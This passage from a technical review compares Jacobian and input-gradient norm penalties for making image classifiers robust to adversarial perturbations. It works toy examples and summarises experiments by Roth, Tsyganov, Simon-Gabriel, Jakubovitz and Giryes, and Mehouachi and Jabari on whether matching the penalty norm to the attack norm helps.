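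The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's l2 length, and equals its largest singular value. To find the singular values, take

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 21 and 4. The singular values are their square roots, 4.58 and 2, so the spectral norm is 4.58. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, here $21+4=25$. With $K$ classes, and at least as many pixel values, the Frobenius norm lies between the spectral norm and $\sqrt K$ times the spectral norm.

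The spectral norm measures both the perturbation and the change in the scores in l2. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use the general version, the $(p,q)$ operator norm:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q .$$

Here $p$ is the attacker's norm and $q$ is the norm for the change in the scores. In earlier formulas, $q$ was the dual of $p$. The table gives the rule for each combination of $p$ and $q$ and its value for the toy Jacobian.

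| Attack norm $p$ | Score change in l1 | Score change in l2 | Score change in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Largest l1 norm of a column: 4 | Largest l2 norm of a column: 4 | Largest absolute entry: 4 |
| l2 | NP-hard: 5.74 | Largest singular value: 4.58 | Largest l2 norm of a row: 4.47 |
| l-infinity | NP-hard: 9 | NP-hard: 6.71 | Largest l1 norm of a row: 6 |

The earlier l-infinity attack on this classifier confirms the bottom row. With a budget of 0.1, it changed the two scores by −0.6 and 0.3. The size of that change is 0.9 in l1, 0.67 in l2 and 0.6 in l-infinity, each 0.1 times the corresponding norm in the row.

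The NP-hard cases are easy here only because the matrix is tiny. When the score change is measured in l1, the norm can be found by trying every combination of plus and minus signs on the rows, adding up the signed rows each time, and taking the largest dual norm among the sums. With ten classes, there are only 512 combinations to try, since reversing every sign leaves the norm unchanged, but with a thousand classes the search is infeasible.

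Whatever the choice of $q$, the operator norm limits the matched gradient penalty:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*} \le \|J\|_{p,q}\,\|\nabla_z L\|_{q^*},$$

where $\nabla_z L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. So matching a Jacobian penalty to an attack fixes $p$ and leaves $q$ open.

### Penalising score differences

All of these norms count some changes that can't affect the decision. If a perturbation raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, but the Jacobian may still be large in that direction. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proposed, avoids this by using the differences between the rows:

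$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \|J_j - J_k\|_2^2 .$$

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, preferred the Frobenius norm, partly on grounds of cost. It needs the norms of $K$ gradients, whereas the cross-Lipschitz penalty needs the norms of $K(K-1)/2$ differences. But expanding the square shows that nobody has to compute the differences one by one:

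$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \|J_j - J_k\|_2^2 = 2K\,\|J\|_F^2 - 2\,\Big\|\sum_k J_k\Big\|_2^2 .$$

For the toy Jacobian this is $100-34=66$. The right-hand side equals $2K$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with its average row subtracted from each row, so the two penalties should take about the same amount of computation.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also showed that, to first order, the l2 distance to the nearest decision boundary is at least the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$. For the toy image, this bound is 0.071 and the actual distance is 0.087.

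In *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the two-class case ties these penalties together. Let $s$ be the probability of the correct class and $\nu$ the l2 norm of the difference between the two rows. For a correctly classified image and a ReLU network,

$$\underbrace{(1-s)^2\nu^2}_{\text{squared input gradient}} \;\le\; \underbrace{s(1-s)\,\nu^2}_{\text{curvature}} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

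The middle term is the spectral norm of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and some defences penalise this norm directly. For the toy image, the three terms are 4.70, 7.76 and 12.5. The gradient and curvature penalties are therefore cross-Lipschitz penalties with weights that depend on confidence, and the gradient penalty gives almost no weight to images the network classifies with high confidence.

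Guo and colleagues conjecture that penalising $\nu^2/2$ may be equivalent to penalising $\|J\|_F^2$. Subtracting the same vector from both rows of $J$ leaves every decision unchanged, so training can lower the Frobenius norm until the rows are opposites, at which point $\|J\|_F^2 = \nu^2/2$. In the toy classifier, making the rows opposites would lower the squared Frobenius norm from 25 to 16.5. In two-class experiments with two small networks, both penalties gave similar robustness, which is consistent with the conjecture.

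Their formulas for the smallest successful perturbation, like the earlier one for a linear classifier, measure the row difference in the dual of the attack's norm. A cross-Lipschitz penalty matched to l-infinity attacks would therefore use l1 norms of the differences.

### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it instead from random combinations of the scores. If $u$ is a random vector of length 1 with one entry per class, then

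$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|J^\top u\|_2^2\,\right].$$

The vector $J^\top u$ is the gradient of the single number $u^\top z$ with respect to the pixels, so one backward pass computes it. The training code draws a new $u$ for each image, multiplies the squared length of this gradient by $K$, and backpropagates through the result to update the parameters.

For the toy Jacobian, whose squared Frobenius norm is 25, a single draw of $u$ can give an estimate anywhere between 8 and 42. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, and in training the errors of different images partly cancel. With batches of 100 MNIST images, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy or in the final Jacobian norm between using one draw per image and computing the norm exactly.

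*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses this kind of estimator. It applies the random vectors to the scores so that the backward pass can reuse the forward pass already run for training. Applying them to the pixels would require another forward pass. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026), which concerns neural models of dynamics, shows that penalising the change in a network's output under small random input noise also amounts to a Frobenius penalty.

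### The power method for operator norms

The spectral norm takes more work because the software has to search for the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. The power method starts from a random perturbation $v$ and repeats two steps:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Jv}{\|Jv\|_2}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}.$$

The first step measures how the scores change along $v$, and the second finds the perturbation that most strongly produces that change. In the toy case, starting from $v=(1,0,0)$ and multiplying alternately by $J$ and $J^\top$ gives the estimates 4, 4.47, 4.56 and 4.58.

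For other operator norms, each step uses the best first-order direction for that norm. With an l-infinity attacker, $v$ becomes $\operatorname{sign}(J^\top u)$. If the score change is measured in l-infinity, $u$ is nonzero only at the score that changed most.

An older shortcut penalises the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. For ReLU networks, the product of these norms is an upper bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm at every image. One round of the power method per update is enough because the weights don't depend on the image. But the bound can be very loose. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Roth and colleagues, this penalty barely changed the Jacobian's singular values at test images, whereas penalising the Jacobian's own spectral norm reduced them considerably.

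*DREG* (2026) proposes a layer-wise penalty that does depend on the image:

$$\frac1N \sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_i \phi'\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $W_i^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights leading into neuron $i$ of layer $\ell$, $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is that neuron's input and $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian. In a ReLU network the slope is 0 or 1, so the penalty is weight decay on the neurons that are active for the image. It needs no extra backward pass to evaluate, but it ignores how the layers combine, and changes that pass through one layer may cancel in the next.

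### TwINEst

The power method can also get stuck. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give a simple example, the (2, ∞) norm of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is 2. If the second entry of the random starting vector is more than twice the size of the first, the second output is the larger one. The method then keeps only that output, moves to $(0,1)$ and stays there, returning 1. This happens for about 29.5% of random starts, and more rounds don't help.

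Tsyganov and colleagues wanted to penalise the largest l2 norm among the columns of the Jacobian, with classes as rows and pixels as columns. This norm measures the greatest effect that any one pixel value has on the scores. It is the (1, 2) norm in this layout, but they call it the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian with pixels as rows. The penalty is matched to l1 attacks, although they tested it with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 2/255.

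Their estimator, TwINEst, relies on the fact that the diagonal of $J^\top J$ holds the squared norms of the columns:

1. Draw a vector $X$ of random signs, one for each pixel value.
2. Compute $J^\top(JX)$ and multiply it entry by entry by $X$. On average, this gives the diagonal of $J^\top J$.
3. Average over several draws and pick the pixel value with the largest entry.
4. Compute the norm of that column exactly.

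The toy Jacobian's columns have squared norms of 16, 8 and 1. The draw $X=(1,1,1)$ gives the estimate $(8,2,3)$, and $X=(1,-1,1)$ gives $(24,14,-1)$. Both are poor estimates of the diagonal, but both rank the first pixel highest, so the last step returns the exact norm of that pixel's column, 4.

Tsyganov and colleagues proved how many draws are enough to find the column with the largest norm with a given probability. This number grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the largest and second-largest squared column norms. For TwINEst++, a variant that treats the dominant part of $J^\top J$ exactly, it grows only as $1/\Delta$. On random 5,000 × 5,000 matrices with $\Delta = 0.1$, TwINEst became reliable after about 400 iterations. In training, they used only five multiplications by the Jacobian or its transpose to compute each penalty, so the penalty probably often acts on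 a column that is large but not the largest.

### What the penalties cost

One multiplication by $J$ or $J^\top$ takes about as much computation as a backward pass, and training must also backpropagate through the result. The table shows the number of these multiplications, labeled as products. Its last column shows training time relative to the same network without a penalty.

| Method | Work for each penalty | Training time |
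|---|---|---|
| Squared l1 or l2 gradient, finite differences | One extra forward and backward pass | 2.5 times on CIFAR-10; 1.6 to 1.7 times on ImageNet (l2 only) |
| Frobenius, exact | One product per class | – |
| Frobenius, one random projection | 1 product | 1.3 times on MNIST; about 2 times on CIFAR-10 |
| Spectral, power method | 3 products (Tsyganov and colleagues) or 10 rounds of 2 (Roth and colleagues) | About the same as PGD training with as many steps |
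| (1, 2) norm, TwINEst | 5 products, 4 of them in parallel | – |
| Seven-step adversarial training, for comparison | 7 attack steps | 5.3 to 5.9 times on CIFAR-10 |

The training times come from different networks and hardware, so only large differences are informative. Finlay and Oberman measured both penalties and adversarial training on one CIFAR-10 network, so their figures are the most useful for comparing the two approaches. Training took about 2 hours without a defence, 5 hours with either gradient penalty and 11 to 12 hours with adversarial training. On ImageNet, the l2 penalty raised the training time from 20 hours to 33 or 34 on four graphics cards.

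Applying the penalty during only part of training reduces computation further. Jakubovitz and Giryes add the Frobenius penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training, so it can also be applied to existing networks. Tsyganov and colleagues found that applying their penalty at only one step in 50 added almost no training time and still raised clean CIFAR-100 accuracy by up to one point.

### PGD training as an operator-norm penalty

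The power method costs about as much as PGD because the two do nearly the same calculation. Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, PGD training is a penalty on the Jacobian's operator norm. Writing $f(x)$ for the vector of scores, the two training problems are

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q \;=\; L(x) + \lambda\epsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q} .$$

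The theorem requires that:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.
- All perturbations within the budget stay inside one linear region, where no ReLU switches on or off.
- The attack maximises the lq distance between the clean and attacked scores.
- PGD's step size tends to infinity.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or infinity.

Inside one linear region, $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ is exactly $J\delta$, so the equation follows from the definition of the operator norm. PGD's forward pass multiplies the current perturbation by $J$, and its backward pass multiplies the result by $J^\top$. With an infinitely large step, the projection discards the old perturbation and scales the new direction to the full budget. These are the power method's updates, so the equivalence holds even if both stop early, and PGD can get stuck where the power method does, as in the two-by-two example.

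Ordinary adversarial training doesn't meet these conditions. Its attack usually maximises cross-entropy, which fixes the direction in the scores as the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, instead of searching for the direction of greatest change. Perturbations within a budget of 8/255 also usually cross many ReLU boundaries. Roth and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little within the budget. On CIFAR-10, they found that a network's last hidden layer stayed close to its linear estimate across the whole training budget after either adversarial training or a spectral penalty. An ordinary network was much less linear, so the approximation is probably worse early in training.

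They also use the theorem to argue against penalties that take less computation. A gradient penalty corresponds to only one round of the power method, which generally doesn't find the direction that changes the scores most, and penalizing the Frobenius norm limits the change in that direction only indirectly. But the direction that changes the scores most is not always the best attack. In the toy classifier, a step of l2 length one changes the margin by 5.56 along the power method's final direction and by 5.74 along the input gradient. With two classes and a linear network, the gradient already gives the best attack direction. The argument is stronger for nonlinear networks with many classes, where the gradient at the clean image may point towards the wrong class or change direction as the input moves away from that image.

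### Generalisation from training images to test images

All these penalties act on training images, and a Jacobian that is small there need not be small at new images. Wu and Li proved a bound on this gap, with separate versions for l2 and l-infinity attacks. They begin with the chain rule, which for cross-entropy gives

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,\|J\|_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\nabla_x L\|_1 \le \sum_{k,i} |J_{ki}| .$$

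They then replace the loss under attack with a surrogate equal to the clean loss plus a penalty that grows with the budget. The penalty uses the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm for l2 attacks and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for l-infinity attacks. With high probability, the surrogate's average on new images exceeds its training average by at most a complexity term plus a term that shrinks as the number of training images $n$ grows.

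For l-infinity attacks, the complexity term is proportional to

$$r\,\sqrt{P/n},$$

up to logarithms, where $r$ is a limit on the average sum of absolute entries over the training images and $P$ is the number of parameters. The l2 version has one part proportional to the average squared Frobenius norm and another proportional to its square root. In both versions a smaller Jacobian on the training images gives a tighter bound.

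The guarantee covers only the surrogate loss, which relies on a first-order approximation of the true loss under attack. The bound is also far too loose to be numerically useful. Wu and Li trained a network with roughly 100,000 parameters on 1,000 MNIST images. Even with their strongest l-infinity penalty, the bound allows a gap of more than 10,000, whereas random guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

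The measured gaps between training and test robust accuracy loosely follow the theory. Under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03, the strongest penalty reduced the average sum of absolute entries from 2,289 to 76.7, and the gap fell from 14.4 to 11.0 points. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, a weak penalty reduced the average squared Frobenius norm from 1,280 to 10.3 and raised robust test accuracy from 69.2% to 86.7%, but the gap rose slightly, from 12.6 to 13.3 points. The network without a penalty had only 81.8% robust accuracy on the training images, which left less room for a gap.

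## Does a penalty work better when its norm matches the attack's?

In theory, a penalty should work better when its norm matches the attack's. To first order, an attacker can raise the loss by the budget times the gradient's dual norm, and a matched penalty reduces that norm directly. Few researchers have tested this directly, and their results show no clear advantage for matched penalties. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that l1 and l2 gradient penalties protected CIFAR-10 networks about equally well against an l-infinity attack, although the l1 penalty is the matched one. Tsyganov and colleagues compared four Jacobian penalties under what was almost certainly an l-infinity attack, and the best one was matched to l1 attacks. But these tests leave out the cases where theory predicts the largest differences. None of them used an l1 attack, and the only l0 attack was weak.

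### When matching should matter

The derivative of a penalty with respect to each gradient entry shows how hard training pushes on that entry. The three penalties push very differently on the entries of the uneven gradient from the earlier example, (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5).

| Penalty | Matched attack | Push on each entry |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | l-infinity | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| l2 norm | l2 | (0.93, −0.31, 0.15, 0.15) |
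| l-infinity norm | l1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

Each row is also the matched attacker's best perturbation for a budget of 1. The l1 penalty pushes every entry toward zero with equal force, so it tends to remove the small ones first and leave the large one. The l-infinity penalty pushes only on the largest entry, until another becomes larger.

Training can't adjust the entries one at a time, however, because they all depend on the same parameters. In a convolutional network, each filter also acts at every position in the image. A change to the parameters may therefore shrink all the entries by about the same factor, which lowers every norm by that factor. Suppose that $\|g\|_1 = c\,\|g\|_2$ for every image, and that $c$ stays the same throughout training. Then

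$$\lambda\,\|g\|_1 = \lambda c\,\|g\|_2 ,$$

and the l1 penalty is simply the l2 penalty with a different weight. Matching can help only if the penalties change the gradient's shape as well as its size.

Increasing a penalty's weight $\lambda$ usually makes a network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy, so one penalty can beat another just because the researchers chose a better weight for it. The fairest comparisons try many weights for each penalty and compare networks with the same clean accuracy.

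### l1 and l2 gradient penalties on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared matched and unmatched penalties on networks of one design, with six convolutional layers. They penalised either the l1 or the l2 norm of the input gradient at a range of strengths. They trained other networks of the same design with one-step adversarial training in l-infinity or l2, with seven-step PGD training, or with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The test attack was l-infinity PGD, so the l1 penalty was the matched one.

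The l1 and l2 penalties gave almost identical trade-offs between clean accuracy and vulnerability, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that the two norms are interchangeable once the weights are rescaled. The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a much worse trade-off at high strengths.

Their explanation is that the two gradient norms rise and fall together. When they plotted each network's average l1 norm against its average l2 norm, the points lay close to a straight line whose slope did not depend on the training method. One would expect this if a gradient's entries behaved like independent random draws with mean zero and equal variance. For draws from a normal distribution, the l1 norm is about $0.8\sqrt d$ times the l2 norm, or 44 times on CIFAR-10. The rule for comparable budgets gives the l2 penalty $\sqrt d \approx 55$ times the weight of the l1 penalty. The two penalties therefore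 differ by only about 25%, so it makes sense that the curves nearly coincided.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that protecting a network against attacks in one norm also protects it against attacks in others. Their evidence supports this for l-infinity and l2, at least for small perturbations. The test budget was only about 1.3/255, and the networks were small. Other attacks gave essentially the same results, but the main comparison includes no sparse attack.

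The l1 and l2 norms are also poor measures of the largest entry, which an l1 attacker exploits. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient equal 1, raising one of them to 20 increases the l1 norm by 0.6% and the l2 norm by 6%, but makes the l-infinity norm 20 times as large. To first order, an l1 attack with a budget of 1 then does 20 times as much damage. With the usual budget of 12, which the attacker has to spread over at least twelve values, it does about 2.6 times as much. The straight line that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found could therefore hold even if the choice of penalty mattered a lot for l1 attacks.

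Even the link between the l1 and l2 norms may not hold at larger budgets. Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients after l-infinity training, which means the ratio between the two norms had changed. Both findings can be true if the ratio stays fixed only under fairly weak training, but nobody seems to have checked.

The tie may also arise because penalties act on training images, while attackers target test images. In further experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. If penalties control gradients poorly outside the training set, a difference between two penalties could shrink on test images.

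### Clean accuracy and random noise

Lyu and colleagues compared only two of their penalties, and only on clean MNIST images, by training on the matching one-step attacks.

| Network | No penalty | l-infinity attack (l1 penalty) | l2 attack (l2 penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |

The figures are test errors, and the l1 result for the fully connected network comes from an earlier paper. Lyu and colleagues interpret these figures as a consistent advantage for l2, but on the convolutional network the two penalties differ by two errors in 10,000 test images.

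They tested robustness only with Gaussian noise, and only for the l2 penalty. At a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty lowered the error of the fully connected network from 2.42% to 1.29% and that of the convolutional network from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference at that noise level (16.80% against 16.88%). Noise is also a poor substitute for an attack when comparing penalty norms, because its effect depends on the gradient's l2 norm. A noise test should therefore favour an l2 penalty whatever norm an attacker would use.

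### One Frobenius penalty against attacks in three norms

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian against an l2 attack (DeepFool), an l-infinity attack (FGSM) and an l0 attack (JSMA). They compared it with the cross-Lipschitz penalty and a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the input gradient. Since all three penalties use l2 norms, the experiment can show whether their ranking changes when the attack uses another norm, but not whether a matched penalty would have done better.

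The DeepFool results are reported as the average l2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the network, as a percentage of the image's l2 length. Higher percentages mean more robustness.

| Penalty | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Input gradient | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
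| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Frobenius | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |

The MNIST comparison slightly favours the Frobenius penalty, because Jakubovitz and Giryes added it after ordinary training but used the other two throughout training. When they added all three after ordinary training, the figures were 24.03%, 29.99% and 34.24%, in the same order.

The Frobenius penalty also came first under FGSM on both datasets, even though FGSM is an l-infinity attack. An l2 penalty can therefore help a good deal against l-infinity attacks, but the experiment included no l1 penalty to compare it with.

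Under JSMA, the Frobenius penalty did best on CIFAR-10, but the input gradient penalty beat it on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the mismatch in norms. If an attacker changes $n$ pixels by $A$ each, the l0 count is $n$ however large $A$ is, while the l2 length is $\sqrt n\,|A|$. They conclude that an l2 defence works better against small changes to many pixels than against large changes to a few.

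This explanation doesn't fit their own results very well. The penalty that did better on MNIST also uses the l2 norm, and the Frobenius penalty did better on CIFAR-10 despite the same mismatch. In another MNIST experiment, they penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the second-to-last layer instead of the last. This improved results under JSMA and worsened them under FGSM, although the norm was the same.

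Their general point about l2 and l0 is sound, but l2 robustness does offer some protection against l0 attacks. On an MNIST image, changing eight pixels by the full range of 1 and changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 both give an l2 length of about 2.8. A network that withstood every l2 perturbation up to that length would also withstand any change to seven pixels. The JSMA test on MNIST changed one pixel at each of 80 steps, so it could change far more pixels than such a guarantee covers.

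The weight of the penalty matters as much as the choice of penalty here. When Jakubovitz and Giryes raised the weight of the Frobenius penalty from 0.01 to 2 on CIFAR-10, the perturbation needed to fool the network rose from 1.80% to 4.83%. At the lower weight, the Frobenius penalty would have scored below the cross-Lipschitz penalty in the table. The two penalties are closely related, but Jakubovitz and Giryes take the square root of the summed Frobenius term and not of the cross-Lipschitz term. Some of the gap may therefore come from the square root and the weights.

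Findings on the cross-Lipschitz penalty also conflict. Jakubovitz and Giryes found it better than the input gradient penalty under DeepFool, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found it clearly worse than gradient penalties at high strengths. The two teams used different networks and attacks, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because it covers many strengths.

All three attacks are weak by current standards, and stronger ones could well change the rankings.

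### Four Jacobian penalties on harder datasets

Tsyganov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of penalty norms. They trained a Wide ResNet, a much larger network than those in the earlier tests, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs. They tested four penalties, each the square of a different norm of the Jacobian, and averaged the results over three runs.

The attack budget is reported as 2/255 without a norm. The norm must be l-infinity, since FGSM is an l-infinity attack. An l2 budget of 2/255 would also be far too small to explain the drop in accuracy, as it is less than a tenth of the smallest l2 budget in the earlier table for an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

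On CIFAR-100, accuracy under two-step PGD was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity penalty, which limits the largest effect that any one pixel value has on the scores. On TinyImageNet, the results were:

| Penalty | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Frobenius | 20.7% |
| Spectral | 20.0% |
| Infinity | 19.7% |
| Two-to-infinity | 23.4% |

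The two-to-infinity penalty worked best on both datasets, even though it is matched to l1 attacks. It's less clear which attack the infinity penalty matches, because that depends on how the Jacobian is laid out. Tsyganov and colleagues write it with pixels as rows, so the infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute derivatives for any one pixel value, which also matches l1 attacks. If the rows are classes instead, the norm is the largest sum for any one class, which matches l-infinity attacks. With pixels as rows, then, they tested no matched penalty. With classes as rows, the infinity penalty is the matched one, and it did no better on TinyImageNet than training without a penalty.

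A mismatched penalty can still help, because limiting the effect of the most influential pixel value also limits the effect of all of them together. If no single value can move the scores by more than $M$ per unit of change, an l-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon$ can move them by at most about $\epsilon d M$. This bound is loose for the three-pixel classifier, where it is $12\epsilon$ but the true maximum is $6.71\epsilon$.

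The spectral and Frobenius penalties gave similar results, perhaps for the same reason that the l1 and l2 gradient penalties tied. Tsyganov and colleagues report the Jacobian's stable rank, its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. On TinyImageNet this was 30.9 without a penalty, 27.8 with the Frobenius penalty and 28.2 with the spectral one. The Frobenius norm was therefore 5.3 to 5.6 times the spectral norm in all three, so lowering one lowered the other almost in proportion.

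These results are not strong evidence about norms. The PGD attack took only two steps, and the second step mattered, since the network without a penalty had 24.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM but 11.7% under PGD. More steps would probably lower all the figures. The Frobenius and spectral penalties slightly reduced accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-100, to 23.5% and 23.3%, so whether they helped or hurt depended on the attack. The most effective penalty also used the most multiplications by the Jacobian to estimate its norm, and a better estimate might explain some of its lead.

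### Training in a norm just below l-infinity

A matched norm can also make training fail. One-step adversarial training in l-infinity is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which leaves the network robust to FGSM but not to PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) noticed that this happens mostly in l-infinity training and rarely in l2. They replaced FGSM with lp-FGSM, a one-step attack in an lp norm with $p$ between 2 and infinity.

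The attack uses Lyu and colleagues' formula for the best first-order perturbation, so to first order, lp-FGSM training replaces the l1 gradient penalty with an lq penalty, where $q$ is between 1 and 2. Testing these networks against l-infinity attacks shows how their robustness changes as $q$ moves away from 1, the value that matches the attack.

Mehouachi and Jabari first kept $p$ fixed throughout training. With a budget of 8/255 and $p=2$ or $p=4$, training was stable, but the networks had only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step l-infinity PGD. Training with $p$ of 32 or more gave better results at first and then collapsed. The collapse began at $p=16$ on CIFAR-100, while training on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, remained stable at larger values than on CIFAR-10. The networks therefore did better as the training norm got closer to the attack's, until training failed.

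This result doesn't clearly support matching, because the size of the perturbations changed along with the norm. Mehouachi and Jabari used a budget of 8/255 for every $p$, which allows much smaller perturbations in a lower norm. On CIFAR-10, the longest perturbation it allows has an l2 length of 1.74 for l-infinity, 1.05 for $p=16$, 0.23 for $p=4$ and 0.031 for $p=2$. The rule for comparable budgets would have given the l2 attack a budget of 1.74, about 55 times as large. The low accuracy at $p=2$ may therefore come mostly from training on tiny perturbations. The same objection applies to the observation that l2 training doesn't collapse, since their l2 example used a budget of 32/255, or 0.125, a quarter of the usual 0.5.

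Accuracy under l2 attacks hardly depended on $p$. Mehouachi and Jabari take this to mean that l2 robustness is less sensitive to the training norm. But they give the budget for this comparison as 8/255. If the l2 attack also used that budget, it was probably too weak to reveal a difference.

### Choosing the norm for each image

Since no fixed $p$ worked everywhere, Mehouachi and Jabari choose one for each image at each training step. They found that gradients become concentrated in fewer entries when training collapses, and they measure this with a participation ratio borrowed from quantum mechanics:

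$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

$\mathrm{PR}_1$ is 1 when the gradient has a single nonzero entry and $d$ when all its entries have the same size. It determines the angle $\theta$ between the best l2 and l-infinity perturbations through $\cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$, so the angle is large when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries. Lowering $p$ turns the perturbation towards the l2 direction, and the method picks the $p$ that reduces the angle by a chosen fraction $\beta$.

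To do this quickly, it uses an approximation. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of entry $i$ in the gradient's l1 norm. Then

$$q = 1 + \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right), \qquad \Delta H = \sum_i \rho_i\ln\rho_i - \frac1d\sum_i \ln\rho_i ,$$

and $p = q/(q-1)$.

For the uneven gradient $(3, -1, 0.5, 0.5)$, the participation ratio is 2.38 out of a possible 4. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so $\Delta H$ is 0.59. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives $q=1.09$ and $p\approx 12$. For a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is $(0.096, -0.087, 0.082, 0.082)$, compared with FGSM's $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The angle between the gradient and the perturbation falls from 39.5° with FGSM to 35.6°, as intended.

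This is still close to an l-infinity step, even though $\beta=0.1$ is the largest value that Mehouachi and Jabari recommend. With $\beta=0.01$, $p$ would be over 100, and the step would be closer still. The adaptive method is therefore better seen as a small correction to a matched norm than as a reason to use a different one.

The correction prevents most collapses. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under 50-step PGD with ten restarts for a pretrained network given 15 more epochs of one-step adversarial training. The FGSM results come from an earlier paper.

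| l-infinity budget | FGSM training | Adaptive lp-FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.21% | 37.94% |
| 4/255 | 25.86% | 28.35% |
| 6/255 | 0.08% | 19.79% |

At the smallest budget, where FGSM training doesn't collapse, the two methods are practically tied. Mehouachi and Jabari also compared the adaptive step with plain FGSM in a control experiment on CIFAR-10, training both with random starting points and an extra loss term that keeps the scores consistent. One of the three FGSM runs collapsed. The other two averaged 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the 49.62% average of the three adaptive runs. However, the adaptive networks had about three points more clean accuracy.

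Without those additions, adaptive training reached 46.77% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.28% for FGSM training, and took only 2% longer. But on CIFAR-100, with $\beta=0.04$, it also collapsed late in training, after the researchers had saved the network they tested.

### Penalising the gradient's direction

All these penalties control only the size of the gradient or the Jacobian. Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, add a term for direction. Their penalty acts on the correct class's row of the Jacobian, $J_y$, and compares it with a target map $I$ that marks the parts of the image a robust network relies on:

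$$-\lambda_d \cos(J_y, I) + \lambda_m \|J_y\|_2 .$$

The first term rewards a row that points in the same direction as the target, and the second keeps the row small. Noack and colleagues make the targets by taking a network adversarially trained against l2 attacks, averaging its gradients over noisy copies of each image, and setting the values near the mean to zero.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with l2 and l-infinity attacks, the method made networks more robust than a Jacobian penalty did, even though it acts on only one row of the Jacobian. Averaging over noisy copies helped most against large perturbations and against attacks whose norm differed from the one used to make the targets. Better-chosen directions may therefore help when a penalty's norm doesn't match the attack's.

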